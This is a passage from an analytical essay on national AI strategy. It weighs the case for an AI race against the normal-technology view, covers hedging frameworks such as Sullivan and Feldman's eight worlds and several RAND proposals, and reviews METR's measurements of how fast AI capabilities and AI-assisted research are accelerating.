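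A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, applies this argument to the military. Armed forces need models that fit the task and have been tested, certified and built into working systems, so AI is not something a country either has or lacks. American certification can take over a year, and a lead of a few months in the lab could easily disappear in that time.

This is a good argument against planning for a single moment of victory. It is weaker against the compounding-lead argument, which doesn't depend on such a moment. If a leader's advantage keeps growing, there may be a point after which followers cannot recover, even if nobody can say exactly when it came.

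Some critics ask instead who gains from the idea of an AI race. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the AI war. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces such appeals to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. Scale AI and the defense contractor Palantir both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Scale received a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after his essay came out, and it reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

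The story is also useful for opposing regulation. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes how promises set too far in the future for anyone to check keep attracting attention and venture capital.

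But although a motive is a reason to discount someone's testimony, it cannot show that their claim is false. Transformer's reporter accepts that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Interests also differ, since a chipmaker that wants to sell to China gains from the opposite claim. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the institutions that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race. Some promises can also be checked, such as Aschenbrenner's, which came with dates.

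Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, shares the suspicion about motives and adds an argument about war. Sensors can observe more than ever, and weapons can strike quickly and precisely from a distance, but someone has to judge what a situation means and what is worth fighting for before they are used. Lindsay thinks this judgment remains as much a human job as it was in the Bronze Age, and that automating the rest makes armies depend on it more. He grants that AI has an important role in national security and will outperform people at many specific tasks. His examples of real danger are ordinary, such as a government that stumbles into a long war because it expected too much of its machines.

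### Strategies for a long competition

If power comes from using AI, governments should spend on putting it to use. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give this advice: "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." On Ding's account, promoting diffusion would mean training many competent technicians and engineers as well as a small elite. The contributor to The Cipher Brief wants legislation modeled on the GI Bill, which supported American veterans after the Second World War, to help workers displaced by AI. The same writer wants the United States to work with Australia, Japan, the European Union and South Korea to set safety standards and secure chip supplies. Military policy would focus on getting tested systems to the forces faster.

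If AI is not a turning point, states can meet its specific dangers with specific controls. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI will change jobs slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary measures. They call a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that have not happened, burdens people who did not cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They regard export controls on chips as a modest step, and think that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. They oppose building a whole policy on keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, because AI has no physical bottleneck like a bomb's uranium and other states can match the best models within months.

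They would rather make targets harder to harm through AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products. They are encouraged by automated tools that have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools became a standard part of defense even though they were free for anyone to use, including attackers. They also acknowledge that there were bad periods, including one when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

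This plan needs many agencies, legislators and local bodies to work together, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the US government is not good at. It also needs time. If restrictions give hospitals only a few months and they need years to fix their systems, they will be dangerously exposed in the meantime, even if the final arrangement is sensible. Still, one can accept the advice without accepting the whole normal-technology view. A critic writing as oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, rejects the view but thinks its policy conclusions may be right, because an abnormal technology makes strong defenses even more necessary.

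Jackson argues that countries can win through resilience. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another. AI agents are now entering many such systems, so Jackson expects damaging incidents to become routine. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, only one in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Jackson therefore measures a country's success by its total gains from AI over many years, minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

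Ding compares developing advanced AI to a sprint, and adopting it to a marathon that begins where the sprint ends. Jackson adds that the runners carry buckets of stones, which represent the damage from AI accidents. A state that starts the marathon late can still overtake others if it suffers less of this damage.

Suppose one country gains 10 units a year from advanced AI but loses 4 to accidents, while another starts two years later, gains 9 and loses 1. The first nets 6 a year and the second 8. After eight years both have accumulated 48, and from then on the late starter is ahead.

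The example works only if the leader does nothing decisive in those eight years. Jackson's argument covers the futures between abundance and catastrophe, in which no early winner ends the contest. Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's account of superintelligence will say that there will be no long contest. But resilience is worth its small cost even then, because a country that expects a short contest will have accidents too.

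### Restraint in grand strategy

Most of these proposals assume that the United States should keep competing with China almost everywhere. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen question that assumption in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, where they make the case for restraint. Members of this school of foreign policy think the United States is already very secure because of its position and nuclear deterrent, and should avoid most military commitments abroad. On this view, a gap between great powers matters only if it is large enough to threaten the American homeland, and China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat.

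The strategy that follows puts the economy first. The government would support domestic computing, data and cheap energy, and would welcome a Europe that defends itself. It would impose fewer trade restrictions because China, which controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and 90% of its rare earth processing, can retaliate. Looser partnerships among states, companies and investment funds would matter more than traditional alliances. Lonergan and Jensen also hope AI-enabled drones could replace some personnel, letting the armed forces shrink without losing strength.

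They acknowledge the tensions. Restraint attracts economic nationalists, who want tariffs and less immigration, but AI companies need foreign talent, data and minerals. The same companies would have great influence over a strategy built around their growth. The hope for smaller armed forces is also hard to reconcile with Lindsay's argument that automated war depends more on people.

The bigger risk is that restraint relies so heavily on the nuclear deterrent. If the deterrent holds, the United States can be relaxed about who has the better model, but if AI weakened it, a country that had cut its forces and loosened its alliances would have few other protections.

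### What 2026 did to the argument

Several skeptics also made predictions about AI's capabilities that fared badly in 2026. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a guide to their view for AI as Normal Technology that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan called it achievable in the lab, although he noted that the term covers everything from automated tinkering to replacing the world's AI researchers. He also said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which scientists connect apparently unrelated fields.

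In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in March Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said he was pretty sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Alpöge says, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he steered the work toward combining two quite different ideas and that Claude then far outpaced him. A human therefore supplied part of the connection, but the phrase "nowhere close" was still wrong.

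Lindsay had put the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He meant a single system that outperforms people at everything, so the proof does not refute him. But it does make such confidence much harder to defend.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their main claim was about effects, and that a proof about prime numbers does not change how a hospital is run. They had already told readers in the September 2025 guide that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to agree with them and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree, because they expected slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing fast. On November 19, 2026, the day before Alpöge's announcement, Lee Vinsel still argued in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people were taking up generative AI in a thoroughly normal way.

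The reply is a good one for the wider economy, but it is much weaker where an advance needs few adopters. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adapt. They mean misuse in general, but the point applies at least as well to a state's hackers, who work in one organization with money and a strong motive. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that defenders can use the same tools, but this is true only as long as no state keeps a better one to itself.

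AI research is a similar case, because a lab is a single organization that already uses AI heavily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work on anything people can test definitively, including better AI. Narayanan thinks creative research cannot be tested that way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, released in August 2026, he and his colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. They concluded in AI as Normal Technology that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from two papers and from agents that predate the November proof.

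Narayanan has also qualified the theory. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor said the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In July 2026 he said it was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denies that self-improvement would lead automatically to superintelligence or sudden mass unemployment. But his qualification makes the case against a turning point depend partly on a forecast about AI capability, the kind of forecast on which the skeptics did worst in 2026. He and Kapoor had warned in the guide that if they were wrong, they would more likely be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong", because the parts of their view depend on one another.

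## The case for hedging until the answer is clearer

Both camps have made forecasts that failed, Aschenbrenner about politics and Narayanan about what AI could do. People who favor hedging conclude that a government should not stake its strategy on anyone's forecast.

### Costly mistakes in both directions

The case for hedging under uncertainty depends on both possible mistakes being serious, because a government could simply risk making a minor one. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, thinks both would be very damaging. If the United States puts everything into AGI and fails to get it, it could lose hundreds of billions of dollars and let China cement its industrial dominance. If it dismisses AGI and turns out to be wrong, it will have to accept Chinese technological domination or spend more on catching up than it would have spent in the first place.

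Some of these choices are also hard to reverse. If the Navy cancels a submarine to pay for data centers, the designers and shipyard workers find other jobs, and a later president cannot easily reorder it. A government that waits can still cancel the submarine next year. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, gives irreversibility even more weight. Leaders owe special duties to their own citizens, but Cibralic argues that they may weigh national interests only when choosing among strategies that keep catastrophic and irreversible risk to anyone within a limit.

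The argument also assumes that useful evidence will arrive while there is still time to act on it, which is its least secure premise. If a country doesn't learn that AI is decisive until a rival uses it decisively, it will have gained nothing by keeping its options open.

Hedging means judging each measure by how well it would do in each possible future. Protecting AI labs against theft does well because their secrets have value even if AGI never comes. Moving all research into one secret compound does badly because it makes sense only if a single lead will be decisive. Hedging is different from a compromise between a crash program and no program. That compromise might be a half-sized crash program, which would cost a lot, alarm China and probably finish second.

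Hedging also rules out doing nothing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says nobody knows whether AGI is possible or whether people could control it, but argues that policymakers must still take precautions against the worst outcomes. Mitre and Predd justify their research on similar grounds, accepting human-level AI as technically credible because a government that assumed otherwise might be "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives".

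### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

The most systematic version of the argument is the article that Sullivan and Feldman published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. They think that every confident AI policy contains hidden assumptions about the future, and they bring these out with three questions:

- Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or will it plateau for a long time? They call the second outcome "bounded and jagged" intelligence. Such AI would still be impressive, but it would be uneven and would eventually reach limits.
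- Will breakthroughs be easy to copy, or will catching up be slow and costly?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it putting its resources elsewhere and planning to imitate American advances later?

Two answers to each question make 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, possible worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main task for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
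| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lone lead and keep other countries' trust |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Withstand AI-enabled threats from many directions |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defenses |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Keep innovating and adopt AI quickly |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into safety and prosperity |
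| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad before Chinese ones |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make trusted systems the world's default |

Sullivan and Feldman think Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project only in World One. In World Two, they expect the United States to reach superintelligence without one, and it could slow down for safety. But they warn that China would probably start racing "overnight" once America succeeded, so World Two could quickly turn into something like World One.

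Controls on chip exports show how much a policy's value can vary from one world to another. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls as far as the government could enforce them, at every layer of the semiconductor supply chain. Allies would have to help, or chips would reach China through third countries. In World Five the controls would still slow China, but American influence would depend on getting American systems into wide use abroad, and strict export rules could get in the way.

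In World Three, the value of American controls depends on why catching up is easy. If China has built its own advanced chips and the systems around them, the controls are practically useless. If Chinese labs keep up by distilling or stealing models, the controls are less valuable than in World One but still give the United States time. In World Seven, the controls might even backfire, because China could get around them by quickly replicating the technology, while other countries would find it harder to adopt American systems.

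Export controls can also change which world the United States ends up in. Sullivan and Feldman point out that tighter controls make catching up harder, but over a longer period may do the opposite by giving Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips. The Hindustan Times column *The Jensen Huang Panic* argues that letting Chinese developers use advanced chips in offshore data centers drew business away from China's chip plants. It also cites a Reuters report that renewed controls on chips and distillation were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. Controls could have both effects, slowing China for a year but speeding up the arrival of a rival chip industry over ten.

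It is hard to say whether keeping or lifting chip export controls is easier to reverse. A government can lift controls in a day but cannot recall chips it has let a rival buy, which is a reason to keep controls while in doubt. But it also cannot undo any growth in China's chip industry that the controls cause.

### Base case, stress test and revision

Sullivan and Feldman propose that officials start with a base case, the world they think most likely, and check whether each proposed policy makes sense there. They would then look at the worlds in which the United States is most exposed, such as World One, and ask what could prevent or soften the worst outcomes, even if those worlds seem unlikely. The resulting strategy fits the base case but can survive the others. To build it, officials need to know which policies work in several worlds, which can be reversed, and which would do damage if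 the base case proved wrong.

If a government thinks World Seven is most likely, chip controls look hardly worthwhile. But in World One it would badly want them, and it could not get back chips that had already been sold. It might therefore restrict only the most advanced chips, which matter most for large training runs, and allow free sale of the rest. It could tighten the rules if Chinese labs began taking longer to reproduce each American advance, and drop them if Chinese chips became as good as American ones.

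The last step is continual revision. Intelligence agencies would watch the pace of progress at the frontier, the speed of copying and the direction of Chinese investment, and would update their estimates of how likely each world is. The National Security Council would test policies against all eight worlds and have a plan ready for each. Officials would also redraw the matrix when necessary. For example, if superintelligence were clearly within reach, the question of a plateau would no longer matter, and officials could replace it with the question of whether superintelligence would be beneficial or dangerous.

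Even a confident official might want to hedge. If the official is 80% sure of the answer to each of the three questions, and the answers are independent, the chance of being right about all of them is 0.8³, or about 51%. At 60% confidence it is about 22%. The answers are not really independent, because China's decision to race will depend on how fast AI is improving and how hard it is to catch up. Many policies also depend on only one or two of the questions, so an official can get an answer wrong and still choose the right policy. But a strategy that needs all three answers to be right is much riskier than the official's confidence in each one suggests.

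The matrix covers two of the four conditions for a turning point, a break from trend and the leader's ability to stay ahead, but it has no axis for whether better AI turns into national power or whether nuclear deterrence survives. World One might be less dangerous than it seems if a rival with superintelligence still had to fear retaliation. Sullivan and Feldman say that planners could add more axes, but five yes-or-no questions would produce 32 worlds, and no government is likely to keep a plan for each one up to date.

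### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

In August 2025, Webster sorted people into three groups by what they expect from AI. His sprinters believe AGI is imminent and the first country to get it will gain a lasting and probably permanent advantage. They include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. His marathoners, whom he considers dominant among experts in both the United States and China, expect AI to change one industry after another without producing AGI by 2030, if ever. His skeptics think AGI is decades away and worry about a bubble.

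A government of sprinters would build data centers and power plants as fast as possible, hoard advanced chips and try to hold back China's AGI work. It would also guard sites essential to the industry, such as the Spruce Pine facility that produces ultra-pure quartz for semiconductors. Every other long-term defense investment would come second, and the Pentagon might have to scale back or scrap its next fighter aircraft or attack submarine. To hedge against a bubble, sprinters could ask allies to share the cost, loosen chip controls on the Middle East and encourage companies to build data centers abroad. But this could also help Chinese companies get the chips.

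Marathoners think inference (running a finished model for its users) matters more than training a better one. They would build smaller data centers near users, power them with a mix of sources including solar and batteries, and work with allies and with India, whose engineers Webster thinks would be especially important. They can also hedge by investing in other technologies, such as quantum computing, in case AI disappoints, and by doing the groundwork for a huge government data center, without building it yet, in case the sprinters are right.

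Skeptics would pay for AI only where the benefits are indisputable, and would spend more on ships and long-range weapons. Webster thinks their approach is the riskiest because they can do little to hedge except watch, and what they see may be out of date. He notes that the cost of running a model at GPT-3.5's level fell 280-fold in under two years.

This is a bit unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Webster counts among the skeptics. They recommend resilience and wide adoption, which is closer to Webster's marathon than to waiting and watching. A government could follow much of their advice and still hedge.

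Webster prefers the marathon for now. He rejects the skeptics' approach because AI is already powerful and likely to become more so, and the sprinters' approach because AGI seemed unlikely in the near term. He also argues that a marathoner can scale AI efforts up or down as events require. His forecast about AGI looks weaker now, since by late 2026 AI had proved famous theorems and some company leaders were saying that AGI had arrived. His argument about flexibility doesn't depend on that forecast, but it holds only if a government can speed up in time. Webster does not expect advanced nuclear reactors in large numbers until the 2030s, so a marathoner who starts to sprint in 2027 will have to use other sources of power.

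### What RAND would have a government do

Researchers at RAND have produced several versions of the hedge, each meant mainly to avoid a different disaster. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) begin with examples of events that overturned presidents' plans. George W. Bush wanted to reduce American commitments abroad before the September 11 attacks. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions broke out there, and Joe Biden wanted a "stable and predictable" relationship with Moscow before Russia invaded Ukraine. In each case officials could see many of the underlying trends but failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take. Chorev and Predd therefore want Washington to work through the difficult trade-offs of an AI crisis before one happens, and to take practical steps now to reduce the risk.

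Planners can prepare for the worst without expecting it. In RAND's August 2026 interview *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Chorev joked that a planner who sees someone with a bouquet asks who died, but his own forecast was fairly moderate. He expected the United States and China to find it harder than they hoped to turn AI into dominance, because both would still depend on other countries for resources and markets. He also expected emerging powers to fall further behind, because none has the chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy to develop frontier AI.

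Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, are more concerned that the United States has technology policies but no strategy for the wider transformation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed many short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages in AI. Mazarr and Agachi think a national strategy would also have to cover business, government, education and the armed forces, because the gains in national power will come from applying AI to thousands of tasks in those areas. They offer six simplified, archetypal strategies to help officials compare broad approaches. They also suggest beginning with several no-regret steps, which a government would be glad to have taken whatever happened.

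RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* summarizes a separate argument by Mazarr that the leading countries will be those that make their whole societies more competitive. He wants governments to build their own AI expertise, teach AI skills widely and use the technology to cut bureaucracy. These measures would be useful whether AI progress speeds up or levels off, but they take years and would do little to stop a rival that gained a decisive advantage in the meantime.

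Frelinger and Mueller worry most about a ruinous war with China on the way to AGI. They took the name of their AGI Rideout strategy from nuclear planning, in which a country that can ride out an attack does not have to respond at once. In the 1950s each superpower feared that a surprise attack might disarm it. By the late 1960s both had weapons that could survive a first strike, so leaders in a crisis had more time and more room for error. Frelinger and Mueller want the AI competition to change in a similar way.

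They compare the competition to shooting rapids on an unmapped river, rather than to a regatta. The crew has only limited control over the boat's speed, and staying afloat is a large part of the task. Under their strategy, a government would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. This makes sense if the transition to AGI is long, but in a sudden intelligence explosion the country might have no time to become resilient.

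The broadest proposal is Freedom of Action, which RAND published in September 2026. Matt Chessen presents it in RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (2026), where he argues that a country can lose options by committing too early as well as too late. He compares seven archetypal strategies, each of which depends on assumptions that nobody can yet settle. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes them as follows:

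- Dominance, in which the United States leads AI development and suppresses its competitors.
- Co-development, in which an American-led consortium that includes China builds safe superintelligence together.
- Preparedness, in which countries coordinate informally, release AI in phases, report incidents and build the capacity to recover from them.
- Moratorium, a verifiable global halt to AI development above set thresholds.
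- Deterrence, in which the United States halts its own most advanced work and prevents other countries from doing theirs, by destroying their programs if necessary.
- Continuity of society, a last resort in which some people survive in scattered, self-sustaining settlements hardened against AI-enabled threats.
- Acceleration, which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe as a byproduct of making it useful.

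The choice among these strategies depends on five uncertainties: how soon dangerous AI could arrive, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether states can agree on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive advantage, and whether technology controls can suppress a rival's program. Dominance, for example, makes sense only if a decisive advantage is possible and the United States can keep it. A moratorium works only if states can restrain themselves, and deterrence works only if outsiders can suppress a country's AI program.

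Freedom of Action would have the government prepare without choosing yet. It would invest in AI safety and in ways to preserve human agency, learn to monitor frontier AI and the computing power behind it, overhaul the national security institutions, and help citizens and companies respond to disruption. The first two parts resemble the prerequisites that Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) set out in March in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argued that people need an environment where they can live with AI and keep meaningful control, and that nobody can build one unless the competing powers are reasonably stable.

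The priorities of the four proposals suggest different work for a government's first year.

| Proposal | Main worry | Likely work in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Chorev and Predd | A crisis that catches leaders unprepared | Write plans for the worst plausible AI crises and debate the trade-offs |
| Mazarr and Agachi | Technology policy without a national strategy | Start the no-regret steps while comparing the six broader strategies |
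| Frelinger and Mueller | War on the way to AGI | Find the AI industry's weakest points, begin to protect them, and study how to counter a rival's military AI |
| Freedom of Action | Committing too early or too late | Start monitoring frontier AI and computing power, fund research on verifying agreements, and write emergency plans |

A government could do all of this at once, and some of the tasks overlap. RAND's researchers largely agree, but that is only weak evidence that they are right, because they are colleagues and Predd worked on two of the papers. The proposals vary a lot in cost. Writing plans is cheap, but Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes from Freedom of Action that the United States must spend a lot of money just to keep its options open. Overhauling every national security institution would be expensive. It would still count as a hedge if the new institutions were useful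 in most futures, but officials could easily use the word "hedge" to make a very large program sound modest.

### Resilience as a national goal

Most of these proposals rely on resilience, which the RAND paper *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (March 2026) would make the central goal of public policy. The paper defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and applies the idea to individuals, communities and the economy as well as national security.

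Resilience appeals to hedgers because it requires less forecasting than most strategies. A power company that can restore service after a cyberattack benefits whether the attacker used a superintelligent system, an ordinary one or no AI at all. Sullivan and Feldman make resilience the main task in World Three, where dangerous capabilities would spread quickly.

But resilience protects a country best against many small or medium shocks from which it has time to recover. If a rival could disable its nuclear deterrent, spare transformers and well-trained hospital staff would not make up for that. A hedge for World One therefore needs more, such as better protection for nuclear command systems and enough frontier capability to know what a rival's AI might do.

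### Drift, surprise and the default toward racing

A hedge can easily become an excuse for delay. Officials can call almost any policy a hedge, including one they adopted only because they couldn't agree on anything else. RAND says the existing wait-and-see approach to AI has already failed to strengthen society and its institutions. Supporters of hedging usually reply that a real hedge comes with budgets, deadlines and triggers.

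That reply depends on the government having good information. Segal notes that the people who best understand the strengths and weaknesses of new models mostly work in the frontier labs, so a government that wants to track AI progress needs access to them. The signs can also be ambiguous. If a Chinese company matched the best American model within weeks, this might mean that copying was easy, or that China was racing with a large program of its own. Chip controls could be nearly useless in one case and very valuable in the other. Analysts would have to find out how the company did it, and the next model might be out before they knew.

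Sprinters have a different complaint, that a hedge will be too slow if change is sudden. RAND has explored sudden crises in a series of exercises called Day After AGI. Each exercise presents an acute national crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and a simulated national security adviser leads the participants through what it means (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in another exercise concluded that the government would need its capabilities and resilience in place before the crisis. They prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan.

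Hedgers can say that they propose to build exactly this. That is a good answer for plans and trained staff, which a government can have ready within a year or two, but a much weaker one for power plants and secure data centers, which take longer. If the crucial period lasts only months, a country will have to get through it with what it already has. A hedge against sudden change must therefore include some of these slow, expensive projects, and the more of them a government buys, the closer it comes to the pivot it wanted to postpone.

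The most difficult objection is that a hedge that lets frontier AI development continue is itself a choice to race. While officials watch for evidence, companies build more capable AI and other governments react. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. But if both assumptions are true, a race raises the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI, and undermining liberal democracy. A hedger who gives these assumptions even a moderate chance of being true has to count those dangers against letting development continue.

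One reply is that governments do not control the pace of technological progress. Mueller sees a "great propulsive force" in it that governments can influence only a little. Sullivan and Feldman partly agree, since Washington neither owns the leading labs nor decides what they build. But they also show that it has more influence than this suggests. Export and investment controls effectively subsidize American AI companies by holding back their strongest competitors and pushing private money toward domestic firms. When officials call AI leadership a national priority, investors expect favorable rules and take more risk. A government that does these things while waiting for a clearer answer is already favoring one side of the debate.

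Clark thought in September 2026 that American strategy looked mostly like acceleration. He compared it to spending everything on a faster car and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. His own company builds some of the most advanced AI systems, but his comparison points to what a real hedge would need. Slowing down together would require ways to check that a rival had really slowed down, and these have to be developed in advance. If governments fund faster development now and leave verification for later, an agreed pause may no longer be possible.

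## Is AI progress speeding up?

The first of the four conditions for a turning point is a break from trend. To meet it, AI progress must not only be fast but keep accelerating, most plausibly through recursive self-improvement.

### How to measure a time horizon

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that human time is used here as a measure of a task's difficulty, and that the AI usually finishes several times faster than a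 person would.

A model can consistently succeed or consistently fail on individual tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

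AI progress has clearly sped up since 2019, but it is less clear that it is still speeding up. In a revised analysis published in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 onward, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. November's figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is if anything slightly slower than the last of these. The two analyses use different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, the public data look more like a single increase in pace around 2024 than a continuing acceleration.

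*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, argued that the faster pace was temporary and that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power and could no longer grow so quickly. The slowdown had not arrived by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

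The measure becomes less reliable as the tasks get longer. As of January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Its central estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a plausible range of under three hours to over twelve. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

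Critics also object to the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and says METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. METR concedes part of this. It acknowledges that the tasks can be scored automatically, that few of them penalize mistakes, and that none involves working with or against other agents. The people it times are also new to the task, so an employee who knows the project might be much faster.

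### What happens if the trend continues

If the horizon keeps growing from 27 hours in November 2026, the date it reaches a working year of 2,000 hours depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months (January analysis, from 2024 onward) | about 475 hours | about 8,400 hours | May 2028 |
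| 3.6 months (November estimate) | about 270 hours | about 2,700 hours | October 2028 |
| 7 months (original estimate, from 2019 onward) | about 90 hours | about 290 hours | July 2030 |

A return to the old pace would delay the working-year mark by 21 months. An error in the estimate of today's horizon matters less. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR estimates, the date in the middle row is only about four months later.

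But an AI with a horizon of a working year might still be unable to replace an employee for a year. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues this by comparing the benchmark with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates the real-work horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

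Some of this gap comes from how METR times people. If an expert who knows the project is ten times faster than METR's newcomers, which is at the high end of the estimates Naam mentions, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected, which matters more for judging whether there is a break from trend. Four months is a short time to judge a growth rate, but this is at least a measurement of the work that would have to speed up.

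### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on recursive self-improvement comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data from August to October 2026. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in research, as Infobae's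 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but it depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with the independence expected of bank examiners. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly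 how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

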